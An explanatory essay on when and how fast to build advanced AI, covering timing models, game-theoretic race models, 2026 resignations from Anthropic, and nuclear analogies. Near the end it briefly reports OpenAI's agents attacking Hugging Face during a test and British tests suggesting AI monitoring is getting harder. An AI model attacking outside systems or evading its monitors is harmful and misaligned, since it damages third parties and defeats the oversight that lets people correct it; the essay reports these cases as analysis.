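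The 97 percent figure is easy to misuse. It compares building superintelligence now with never building it, and hardly anyone who wants to slow AI proposes never. Bostrom's timing model is more relevant. In that model, safety work reduces the risk by a fixed proportion every year while people continue to die at the ordinary rate. The waits that give existing people the most expected years of life are:

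| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long waits make sense only when the risk is high and safety work reduces it at a moderate pace. If the work goes very fast, researchers soon finish most of it, and if it hardly advances, waiting achieves little. If the risk starts at 99 percent and falls 1 percent a year, the best wait is 35 years. Yudkowsky and Soares, who regard disaster as almost certain, could therefore accept Bostrom's method and still favor a very long halt.

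One of Bostrom's simplifications greatly overstates how many people would die during a delay. To give people an average of 40 more years, he assumes a constant death rate of 1 in 40, or 2.5 percent, a year. The actual rate is 0.75 percent, because most people alive today are fairly young and will die decades from now. In his model, the best time to launch superintelligence is when the risk has fallen to (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*k* + *m*₀), where *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after superintelligence and *k* is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. If the risk falls by 10 percent a year, *k* is about 0.105. With his death rate, developers should launch once the risk falls to 18.6 percent, which takes 8 months from a starting risk of 20 percent. With the actual death rate, they should wait until it falls to about 6 percent, which takes roughly a decade.

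Other changes to the model matter less. If people value each future year 3 percent less than the one before, the best wait grows from 8 months to 2.6 years. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good as life now, the best choice is to launch immediately.

Bostrom then drops the assumption that safety work advances at a steady pace. He expects a burst of progress once researchers have an AGI-level system to study, followed by diminishing returns. In one scenario, AGI is available now, and the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for about four months, 25 percent a year for the next year, and 5 percent a year after that. If the starting risk is 20 or 50 percent, the best pause lasts 1.3 years, ending when the rate drops to 5 percent. He also models safety tests and finds that developers do better if they use the results to choose when to launch than if they fix a date in advance.

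He sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly toward AGI and then be ready to pause before deploying it widely. This is an argument for pausing near the end and against slowing down today. The lower death rate weakens the case against slowing down today, since fewer people would die during a slower approach. The advice also assumes that developers will recognize when they have reached the point to pause and be able to stop there.

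### Jones on growth and survival

Economic growth is a separate benefit, and in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much risk of extinction it could justify. He supposes that AI raises growth to 10 percent a year, about five times the historical American rate, but brings a 1 percent chance of human extinction each year it is used. He values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, or six times what the average person consumes in a year. On these assumptions, another year of AI is worth having, because it adds 10 percent of a year's consumption, while the risk of extinction amounts to an expected loss of 6 percent.

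As people become richer, they value life more relative to extra consumption. They should stop when the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, equals the growth rate divided by the yearly extinction risk. In this example that ratio is 10, so they should continue until the value of life rises from 6 to 10. If the extinction risk is 2 percent a year, the ratio is only 5, which is already below 6, so they should not start.

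The stopping point depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, society should run the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If extra consumption loses its value faster, as economists also commonly assume, society should stop after four and a half years, 57 percent richer, having accepted a 4 percent chance of extinction. Jones says that his extinction probabilities are "completely made up", so these results illustrate what the decision depends on and are not recommendations.

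In a second version, society faces the whole extinction risk at once, when it adopts AI. Under the cautious assumption, 10 percent growth justifies a risk of up to 4.9 percent. Even infinite consumption justifies only 7.1 percent, because money can improve a life only so much. But if AI with 10 percent growth also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises to 29 percent.

For people in rich countries, faster growth is a weak reason to hurry, and the cures Amodei describes are a much better reason than the economic boom Andreessen describes. Growth matters more to poor people, who gain more from each extra dollar and could reasonably accept more risk for faster growth.

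Jones, too, mainly compares using AI with not using it. He notes that delaying until the risk is lower may be best, but leaves that option out of his model. Houlden (2024) added the option of a pause in *The AI Dilemma*, and corrected a programming error in 2025. In the corrected version, he recommends pausing in some cases.

Spending money to reduce AI's existential risk can also, to the extent that it works, reduce the need for delay without making people wait longer for cures. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, finds that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year on this is justified in most of the cases he considers, even if future generations are given no weight.

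### Learning by waiting or by using

Much of the harm from AI might be far less severe than extinction. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) study how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that may turn out to have damaging uses, such as disinformation or cyberattacks. In their model, each industry can switch to the new technology, which improves faster than the old one. If a disaster then reveals the damage, some industries will be unable to switch back. The longer society goes without a disaster, the more confident it can be that none is coming.

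An industry should switch to a new technology when the immediate gain exceeds the expected loss. That loss is the chance that disaster strikes soon, times the chance that the industry cannot switch back, times the damage it would then suffer. The industries with the least potential for harm should go first, and adoption should usually start slowly and speed up as confidence grows. Without regulation, companies adopt too early because they bear only part of the damage. If regulators cannot set a separate tax for each industry, they can still help by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous ones until the risk of disaster is low enough.

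Acemoglu and Lensman find that when the potential damage is large, a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly. They assume that a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. Faster growth also puts more of the benefit in the future, so a short delay loses a smaller share of it. This undercuts the idea that more promising technologies are more urgent to adopt. The result holds even though the decision-maker in the model cares only about average outcomes and has no particular fear of risk.

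The result depends on people learning about the harms at the same rate whether or not they use the technology widely. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) instead assumes that people discover harms by using AI. Faster adoption is then generally better, especially if people can reverse it, because problems come to light sooner. The July incident fits neither assumption neatly, because the harm came to light when OpenAI ran a very large number of agents in a test rather than in widespread use. A company can learn about harms like this without selling its models to everyone.

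### Future generations and disagreements about values

Counting future people makes a delay much easier to justify. Suppose that 100 billion more people will live if humanity survives, a figure chosen only for illustration, and that their lives count as much as ours. At a starting risk of 10 percent, a one-year delay would then need to cut the risk by only about 0.05 percentage points, down from 0.68. This is because the number of lives lost to the delay is still 62 million, while the number lost in a catastrophe is more than ten times what it was without counting future people.

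On this view, the main drawback of waiting is the chance that something else destroys humanity first. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighs that danger against the risk from AI. If the chance of extinction from other causes is 0.1 percent a year, a year's delay has to cut the risk from AI by about 0.1 percentage points to offset it. That is a smaller reduction than people alive today would need to benefit from the delay, but Binder was surprised at how easily a gamble with a risk of a few percent could be rational.

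When Jones gives the future more weight and assumes that AI halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises to about 90 percent, because every later generation lives longer too. This is only an apparent exception, because it again compares having AI with never having it. A one-year delay would make very little difference to later generations, since nearly all of them would still have the longer lives.

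Whether to count future people is a question of values, which Bostrom leaves for later work. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a critic complained that the paper assumes away nearly all the moral and practical problems. Someone replied that its focus on existing people is one part of a more plausible overall view. That is a fair defense of the paper, but it doesn't justify quoting the paper's numbers as a policy.

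Many of the sharpest disagreements are about facts. Andreessen and Amodei both want the cures, but they disagree about whether AI could turn on people. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström calls Bostrom's position abhorrent in *Full speed ahead*, but he is also 58 and fears that AI will kill him before he is 65. If he is right, even a calculation that counts only people now living could favor delay. How fast the risk would fall is also a factual question, and probably the most important one in judging any particular delay. Nobody has measured it, so people who agree on everything else can reach opposite conclusions by guessing differently.

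Better evidence would not settle the moral questions. Jones treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 10 percent of people, though he acknowledges that many people would consider extinction worse. Bostrom notes that people who are old, sick or poor have the most to gain from an early launch and the least to lose, so giving priority to the worst off generally favors speed. Young and healthy people have more time to wait for better odds. A heart patient who accepts risky surgery endangers no one else, but a group that launches a superintelligence for its own benefit puts everyone at risk. None of these models covers who should have the right to make that choice.

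## Why developers race even when they fear the outcome

Bostrom and Jones treat humanity as a single decision-maker choosing when to launch an AI. In practice, several companies and governments decide separately, and each has to guess what the others will do. This can lead to a *race*, in which each developer's speed depends on its fear of being overtaken. Game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on other people's choices, explains how developers can race even if all of them would prefer to go more slowly.

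### Two developers and one choice

In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, describes a simple game in which two developers each own 10 units of value and choose whether to race or hold back. Racing uses up 1 of a developer's units. A developer that races alone takes everything the other owns, but if both race, neither gains an advantage. Racing may also cause a catastrophe that destroys what both own. The table shows one developer's average result for different probabilities of catastrophe.

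| This developer | Its rival | No risk of catastrophe | 50% risk | Certain catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Races | Holds back | 9 | −1 | −11 |
| Holds back | Holds back | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Races | Races | −1 | −6 | −11 |
| Holds back | Races | −10 | −10 | −10 |

If there is no risk of catastrophe, each developer does better by racing whatever the rival does. Racing gives it 9 instead of 0 if the rival holds back, and −1 instead of −10 if the rival races. Both therefore race and end up with −1, although both would have had 0 if neither had raced. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, named after a story about two suspects who each do better by confessing but would both be better off if neither did.

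At a 50 percent risk of catastrophe, a developer's best reply is now to match its rival, racing if the rival races and holding back if it holds back. Game theorists call this a *stag hunt*, after hunters who can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, but any of whom can leave to catch a hare. If catastrophe is certain, racing makes no sense even against a rival that races.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by breaking a promise to hold back, while in a stag hunt, each side wants to keep the promise if it trusts the other to do the same. The trust required may be very high. At a 50 percent risk, a developer should hold back only if it is more than 80 percent sure that its rival will. So two developers who both want mutual restraint will still race if each sees a one-in-four chance that the other will race.

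Grace calls her numbers made up, and her result depends heavily on one of them. She counts catastrophe as a loss of 10 units, no worse than losing the race. On that assumption, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt only when the risk of catastrophe passes 45 percent. If the risk is 10 percent, catastrophe has to be more than 8 times as bad as losing for the game to change. Two developers who agree about the risk can therefore be in different games, because a developer who thinks a rival's victory would be nearly as bad as extinction has reason to race whatever the rival does, and one who thinks it would only be disappointing does not.

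A worse catastrophe also means a developer needs less trust in its rival to justify holding back. At a 10 percent risk, if catastrophe is 10 times as bad as losing, the developer has to be 80 percent sure that its rival will hold back too. If catastrophe is 100 times as bad, it has to be only 8 percent sure. But if the rival is certain to race, the size of the catastrophe makes no difference in this game, because Grace assumes that a second racer adds no danger, an assumption that is doubtful for AI. If a second racer raised the risk from 10 to 15 percent, and catastrophe were more than 16 times as bad as losing, holding back would be best whatever the rival did.

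### How much safety a racing team gives up

Developers also choose how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this as a race among *n* teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

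A team receives a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* measures enmity. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A large *µ* means that skill matters more than cutting corners.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices where no team can gain by changing only its own. They first assume that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. A team that reduces its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*, and winning in a rival's place is worth *s* × *e* to it. But with probability 1/*n* it would have won anyway, and then the reduction only adds *ε* to the risk of disaster. Gain and loss balance when *s* = *µ*/(*en*). The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − *µ*/(*en*), or zero if *µ*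 is at least *en*.

Two bitter rivals, with *e* and *µ* both equal to 1, would each choose a safety level of 0.5, and half of such races would end in disaster. Each team's average payoff would be 0.25. If both took full precautions, each would still win half the time, and its average payoff would rise to 0.5. Both teams would prefer that outcome, but neither can bring it about alone.

Knowledge changes the result:

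- *Each team knows only its own capability, x.* It chooses *s* = *x*/*A*, up to a maximum of 1, where *A* = *en* − *e* + 1. The chance of disaster is 1 − *µn*/((*n* + 1)*A*) if *µ* is below *A*, and *A*ⁿ/((*n* + 1)*µ*ⁿ) otherwise.
- *Every team knows every capability.* The most capable team wins, and only its lead over the second team, Δ, matters. It chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, again up to 1. The chance of disaster is 1 − *µ*/(*e*(*n* + 1)) if *µ* is below *e*. Otherwise it is that same expression plus (*µ* − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹/(*e*(*n* + 1)*µ*ⁿ).

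With *µ* = 2, these formulas give the following chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | 0% | 10% | 5% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0% | 3% | 12% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity between teams never makes the race safer. More teams usually make it more dangerous. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability, because then only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team seldom beats four others. The race is safest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals', because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to cut corners.

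Fear of disaster doesn't stop developers from racing. In a model of five teams that know one another's capabilities, the risk of disaster is still 12 percent when each team considers a disaster ten times as bad as a rival's success (an enmity of 0.1). The two most capable teams are often nearly level, so the leader skimps on safety to stay ahead.

The finding about information is a problem for anyone who wants AI companies to disclose more about their progress, as the AI Futures Project does. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can prevent rivals from building the trust they need for an agreement. But their model doesn't include agreements, so it leaves out the main benefit of openness.

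### Waiting, leading and falling behind

Teams in that model make one choice and then find out who won. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a working paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models a race with multiple rounds. Two states compete for a decisive military or political advantage, and each may learn more about the technology with every round. In each round, a state can wait, deploy a weaker version that it understands well, or deploy the most powerful version it can build. The most powerful version is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states, which both consider worse than losing.

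Stafford and colleagues find that whether a closer race is more dangerous depends on the state that is behind. If it is far behind, or does not much mind losing, it waits, and the risk rises if it catches up. If it dreads losing and is close enough to have a chance, it gambles on technology it barely understands, and the risk falls if it catches up. They compare this second kind of state to a runner who can win only by cutting a corner. The leader may then deploy early as well, to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster. Fear of a German bomb helped push American physicists forward in a similar way. Whether Chinese AI developers are close enough to gamble like this depends on the size of the American lead.

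They also find that a modest safety improvement can make the race more dangerous by persuading states to deploy something they would otherwise have left alone. In one example with fairly low enmity, both states always deploy their most powerful version if it carries less than about a 17 percent risk of disaster. Between 17 and 20 percent, the laggard waits, and above 20 percent the leader waits too. Large improvements still help, and so do small ones when enmity is high, since bitter rivals would have deployed the technology anyway. Partial progress on alignment may therefore not always lower the risk from AI, particularly if developers respond to each improvement by moving faster.

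### A crowd on thin ice

Grace objects to calling AI development an arms race. In *AI Is Not an Arms Race*, a 2023 essay for Time, she compared it to a crowd standing on thin ice, with riches on the far shore. Everyone could reach the riches by walking carefully. But someone might decide to sprint, reasoning that another person may be about to sprint and would do it less carefully. The ice could then break under all of them.

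In the earlier essay she tests this idea on a case that seems to favor racing. The rival puts all its effort into speed. Unaligned AGI has only a 7 percent chance of causing doom and a further 7 percent chance of locking in a mediocre future. The rival is also somewhat more likely than the developer to waste or misuse a victory. If the developer works only on safety, it gives up a 50 percent chance of winning and is certain to lose, but its safety work is half as useful to the rival as to itself. Under these assumptions, the developer should still work only on safety, because making the likely winner safer is worth more than a 50 percent chance of winning without much safety.

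The result depends on the rival using that safety work, which a rival that cares only about speed may not do. Grace concludes more modestly that either speed or restraint can be the better choice under plausible numbers, and her models support this. They don't show that AI isn't an arms race, because a 10 percent risk still produces a prisoner's dilemma with her payoffs. The thin-ice comparison is right for people who fear falling in much more than they mind someone else crossing first, but it won't persuade a government that considers a rival's supremacy intolerable.

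### Racing to the top

Competition that rewards companies for neglecting safety is a *race to the bottom*. Amodei accepts that this happens, but thinks a careful company can counteract it by starting a "Race to the Top". He means making safety a competitive advantage so that other companies copy it, not building safe AI before somebody else builds the unsafe kind. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few such conversations, those companies become much more interested in the practice.

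If skimping on safety lost a company staff and customers, it would gain less speed by skimping and so, in the terms of *Racing to the Precipice*, would skimp less. This is a plausible way out of the trap without a treaty. But it works best for practices that recruits and customers can see. Outsiders can tell whether a company admits independent evaluators, but not how much computing power it has diverted from safety to its next model.

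Amodei admits that the strategy involves a tension, because a leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards but also speeds up the whole field. He says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission, and he believes its record vindicates the strategy overall.

Shaya Zarkesh, who led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic before leaving in the summer of 2026, came to doubt this. *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) says the company was at first unsure whether to do capability research at all, later aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to see pushing the frontier as desirable. The letter argues that believing Anthropic is the most responsible developer makes keeping it ahead seem altruistic and compromises on safety easier to justify. According to a summary of the letter on the Chinese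 site DoNews, *Anthropic前研究员公开信爆火* (杨, 2026), Zarkesh also says that Anthropic's progress pressures OpenAI and Google to concentrate on recursive self-improvement, and that it may also help Chinese developers through distillation (training one model on another's output).

A change in Anthropic's safety policy supports part of this criticism. In 2023 the policy committed the company to pausing training if the risks became too high. Huxiu's *Anthropic研究员辞职 批评AI安全竞赛 两家公司均未负责任行事* (2026) reports that since February 2026 the company has promised to delay development only if it is both in the lead and facing a significant risk of catastrophe. This rule is sensible for a stag hunter who expects others to desert, but it gives a company that is behind no reason to stop. But in November Anthropic decided to postpone training its next model, which is the kind of costly restraint that Zarkesh thought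 it had become reluctant to show.

In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a pseudonymous essay on the forum LessWrong, CA23 (2026) grants that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. CA23 interprets the company's strategy as racing to the most capable AI it can control, then using its lead for alignment research, but expects that lead to be less than a month. If so, Anthropic would have accelerated everyone's AI development for years to gain a few weeks of safety work.

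### The pressure inside a company

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026, after three years there and at OpenAI working on pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces his explanation. Coxon wrote that many people at OpenAI have not deeply absorbed what is at stake. He wrote that people at Anthropic have, but "they are locked in a race to get there first" because they believe nobody else will act responsibly.

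The people Coxon describes would fill in Grace's table differently from one another. Some don't expect a catastrophe and see little reason to hold back. Others do expect one and might be willing to hold back together, but they race because they think the first group will race anyway.

Two senior researchers who remained at Anthropic publicly supported much of what their former colleague said. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Hubinger as saying that the company has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, another team leader, wrote that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI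 companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026).

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team to join METR about two weeks before Coxon resigned. *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) describes colleagues who are terrified of the systems they are building and feel trapped. They expect less conscientious people to take their place if they stop, and fear taking part in enormous harm if they continue. Benton believes competition makes every frontier company spend too little on safety. He would consider it a win just to hold progress at its present pace.

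People who resign in protest are not a representative sample of a company's staff. Hubinger and Marks are harder to dismiss because they had stayed. All four are reliable witnesses to what people at Anthropic believe about their rivals, but they can't show that the belief is true. Altman, Musk and Hassabis all supported Amodei's call to slow down within days of these resignations. If they meant it, several companies may have been racing against rivals who would also have preferred to hold back. Coxon was optimistic about agreements between American companies and thought the attack on Hugging Face had made them more viable.

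### What the models leave out

In the formal models above, developers cannot choose how fast to do research. The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose their precautions, while the states in Stafford and colleagues' model learn at a fixed rate and choose only when and what to deploy. These models are therefore better at explaining why competitors take risks than why they hurry. Grace built a second spreadsheet in which the players can choose their speed, and again found that the best choice depends heavily on the inputs.

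These models of the race also have a single finish line, whereas real developers release one AI model after another and watch what their rivals do. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player can hold back as long as the other did so last time, and the threat of retaliation can sustain that restraint. This works only if the players can observe each other and expect to play again. A company that thinks its next model might give it a decisive advantage has little to fear from retaliation, so this restraint would be weakest near full recursive self-improvement, when it would matter most.

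Rivals can also bargain. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) studies a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact can be self-enforcing because both sides do better by keeping it. When the rewards for being first are high, though, it prevents a race only if the gap between the rivals is neither too large nor too small. Benton warns that American companies that agreed to restrain themselves together could be liable under antitrust law.

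A company's decisions also reflect the aims of different people. Its investors want a return, and in September both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public. Nolan reports that Anthropic's valuation could approach $2 trillion. That much money gives a company a reason to move fast even if it doesn't fear its rivals' AI. Companies can also face pressure to slow down. A few days after Coxon's resignation, Altman said OpenAI would not go public in 2026, and Choe, in *Sounding an AI Alarm*, quotes him citing the work needed on safety and alignment as a reason.

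Finally, the players in these models know how dangerous their choices are, but real developers disagree about the danger. Whoever underestimates it most is the most likely to rush, and in a stag hunt, one such developer is enough to make racing the best choice for the others. Grace points out that the whole world avoids eating sand without any treaty, because hardly anyone wants to eat it. Clear evidence that a certain kind of AI would destroy its maker could stop a race in the same way, if it convinced even the developer least worried about the danger.

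## How a historical comparison can support a policy

Game theory can show how a race might unfold, but not how dangerous AGI would be or whether rivals would keep an agreement to slow down. Nobody has built AGI, so people on both sides look for evidence in the history of other technologies. An advocate of slowing might point out that governments agreed to limit nuclear weapons. An opponent might reply that societies gained enormously from printing despite fears about it. Either fact can support an AI policy only if someone explains why things turned out that way.

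### What makes a technology a turning point

A *turning point* is a technology that changes the course of history in a way that lasts and is hard to reverse. Applying this definition always involves some guesswork, because it means comparing what happened with what would have happened without the technology. The technology's effects must last, not just the knowledge of how to make it. The fax machine, for example, was an important invention but not a turning point. People still know how to make one, but offices dropped it once they had email, and little now depends on it.

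A *general-purpose technology* is one that people can use across most of the economy, that keeps improving, and that leads to further inventions. Electricity is an example, and it was also a turning point. The atom bomb was a turning point too, because it permanently changed relations between the great powers, but it has only one use. A *decisive weapon* wins battles or wars, though its advantage may not last. The longbow helped the English win at Crécy and Agincourt, but they lost the Hundred Years' War, and guns later replaced the bow.

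AGI could fit all of these descriptions, which makes them easy to confuse. Calling it a turning point does not settle whether to slow it down. If its effects would be hard to reverse, early mistakes would do more harm, which is a reason for caution. But a cure for aging would also change history for good, and people would die if it were delayed.

### When an analogy works

An argument from analogy starts from similarities between a known case and a new one, and concludes that the new case also has a further feature of the known case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) explains that such a conclusion usually has only some support and is not certain, and gives examples of good and bad inferences.

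In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann was testing synthetic drugs against muscle spasms. One of them, meperidine, had a chemical structure similar to morphine's, and it made the tails of mice curl into an S, which only morphine had done before. Schaumann guessed that it might also relieve pain, and tests on animals and then on people showed that it did. The inference was sound because a drug's structure helps determine what it does in the body, so meperidine could plausibly relieve pain for the same reason morphine does.

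In the faulty example, swans of the same color often gather in groups. "Having the same color" follows the same logical rules as "having the same length": if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. But it would be absurd to conclude that lines of the same length also gather in groups, because this likeness has nothing to do with why swans flock.

The philosopher Paul Bartha turns this difference into two conditions. First, the shared features must be clearly connected to the outcome in the known case. Second, there must be reason to think the same connection could hold in the new case, with no critical difference that would break it.

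The number of similarities between two cases doesn't determine how well one supports a conclusion about the other. For example, microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, so perhaps simple life could exist on Mars. Mars is freezing today, so it resembles Antarctica more closely than it did 3.5 billion years ago, when it was warmer. But cold makes life harder, so the argument is stronger for ancient Mars, even though it is less similar to Antarctica.

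The connection does not always have to be a known cause. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory and predicted that metal points would attract lightning too, though he knew of no cause linking this property to the other twelve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore describes a strict causal requirement as too narrow. The cause matters for a policy, however, because a government that copies one wants the same result. If nuclear treaties worked because bomb material is scarce, a treaty on software that anyone can copy might fail, even if the dangers are similar.

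Careless arguments about AI often predict its effects from an irrelevant similarity to an earlier technology. One such argument is that printing alarmed the authorities and did more good than harm, so AI, which also alarms people, will do more good than harm. This is weak because the alarm did not cause the good. The argument that the world will survive AI because it has survived nuclear weapons, which also frightened people, is just as weak.

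A weaker conclusion needs less support. An analogy may show that an idea deserves investigation without showing that it is probably true. For example, the history of nuclear treaties could justify research into how countries might verify compliance with a limit on AI, even if it didn't justify imposing one.

### What researchers take from nuclear history

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, searched academic databases and the web for English-language articles and reports, then followed up their references. Hatz included works that were mainly about AI's risks or governance and explicitly drew on the nuclear case. Hatz excluded works that mentioned the comparison without examining a nuclear case or theory, as well as any that made no recommendations.

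These rules favor writers who found the comparison useful. Someone who concluded that we can learn nothing about AI from nuclear history, and so recommended nothing, would not be among the 43. The review is therefore good evidence of how researchers use the comparison, but not of how often it works.

The 43 works cover the early years of nuclear technology, strategy between rival states, international institutions and treaties, and safety regulation within a country. Hatz finds that researchers use the comparison in several ways that do not require AI and nuclear technology to be closely alike:

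- *It supplies concepts.* Some researchers have adapted mutual assured destruction, the idea that neither side attacks because both would be destroyed, into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". Under this scheme, the threat of attacks on AI infrastructure would deter a country from trying to dominate through superintelligence.
- *It warns against mistakes.* Many people have proposed an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. Most of the analyses that Hatz reviewed stress the limits of this model, partly because inspectors can track nuclear material more easily than software.
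- *It widens the range of options.* In the 1940s, officials seriously considered giving an international body a monopoly on dangerous nuclear work. That makes it easier to discuss equally radical plans for AI.

Hatz argues that critics who only list the differences between AI and nuclear weapons overlook these uses. Hatz is right, and it is useful to learn that a nuclear policy would fail for AI. But none of these uses shows that slowing AI would work. An argument that it would work has to meet Bartha's conditions, and then the differences matter a great deal. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology that governments controlled from the start, whereas AI is a general-purpose technology built mostly by private companies. People also have not agreed about AI's dangers as they did about the bomb's after Hiroshima.

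Researchers also can't rerun the Cold War without the treaties to see whether they made the difference. Hatz notes that there is only one case to study, and that the surviving record may be biased. Earlier studies were mostly about the 1940s, while recent ones are more often about later treaties and regulation. Hatz suggests that AI may be developing so quickly that the most relevant part of nuclear history changes before researchers can finish studying it.

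### How a comparison steers policy

People who compare AI to different things tend to recommend different policies. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, draws separate recommendations from three comparisons:

| AI compared with | What stands out | Recommended policies |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear technology | Failures that are global and irreversible | Documented safety arguments, outside audits, incident reports, tracking of compute, export controls |
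| The Industrial Revolution | Growth, along with disruption to jobs | Retraining, wage insurance, competition policy, open standards |
| Personal computers, the internet and phones | A few dominant producers, many users, less privacy | Open models, affordable compute, AI education, privacy by default |

Makrehchi, an engineer at Ontario Tech University, considers the comparisons complementary. Many of the policies are compatible, since a country can audit AI companies and retrain workers at the same time. Others conflict, because a government that restricts exports of a dangerous model cannot also encourage its developer to publish the weights.

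A comparison narrows the choice of policy but does not settle it. The works Hatz reviewed use the same nuclear history to support deterrence, international control, and a club of countries that shares AI's benefits while restricting other countries' access to chips. Even Makrehchi's nuclear list does not include slowing development. People who already favor a policy may also look for a comparison that supports it.

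Makrehchi also reviews seven major changes, from the invention of writing to the internet, and concludes that societies eventually learned to govern the disruption from all of them. Societies took decades to absorb the printing press, and ordinary life continued after 1945 under deterrence and treaties. This record is encouraging, but it could hardly have included a technology that destroyed civilization, because nobody would have been left to compile it.

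### AI as a "normal technology"

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They predict that AI's transformative effects will take decades. A technology can be normal in their sense and still be a turning point, and Narayanan has since put AI on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. But they dispute that AI will change the world suddenly or escape human control.

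In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) explain why they expect AI's effects to come slowly. Researchers improve a model, companies build products with it, users learn to work with those products, and organizations and laws adapt. Each stage takes time, and a better model speeds up only some of them. Air traffic control still runs on mid-20th-century technology, although modernizing it would clearly help. Almost a year after OpenAI added reasoning models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1 percent of users used them on any given day.

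On this view, society has many opportunities to shape AI after researchers develop it, so the speed of development is less worrying. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend *resilience*, the ability to withstand and recover from harm. They think drastic measures against superintelligence would make matters worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, summarizes the opposing view that AI will automate most AI research within a few years and quickly produce superintelligence, which will transform the world soon after it arrives. Another critic, theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, thinks the only fundamental disagreement left is whether AI can do everything people can do, but better. That leaves out speed, since two people could agree that AI will eventually do everything and still disagree about whether society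 will have five years or fifty to adapt.

The evidence from 2026 supports Narayanan and Kapoor most strongly on the economy. In September, Narayanan pointed out that AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies. But these companies still need engineers and release software only moderately faster, and the benefit to users is unclear.

The evidence gives less support to their view of what happens inside AI companies. Narayanan also warned in September that automating research tasks does not necessarily mean faster progress. In November, METR tentatively concluded that AI's help accounted for most of a doubling in the pace of improvement at Anthropic. This covers one company and one kind of task, but it is evidence of the link Narayanan had doubted between automation and faster progress. It falls short of the evidence that he and Ajeya Cotra had discussed in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed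 Limit?*. Cotra suggested AI companies quickly letting AI lead teams, make purchasing decisions and move large sums of money, and Narayanan agreed that this would substantially change his views.

The guide also makes two claims about safety that look weaker now. The first is that AI's risks arise when people deploy it, not when they develop it. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that running thousands of agents is a form of deployment, and that better isolation is the kind of resilience they want. Even so, the harm came before any customer had a chance to adapt. The second claim is that controlling AI without aligning it does not seem "particularly hard". The British tests of December suggest that monitoring, one of the main methods of control, is getting harder.

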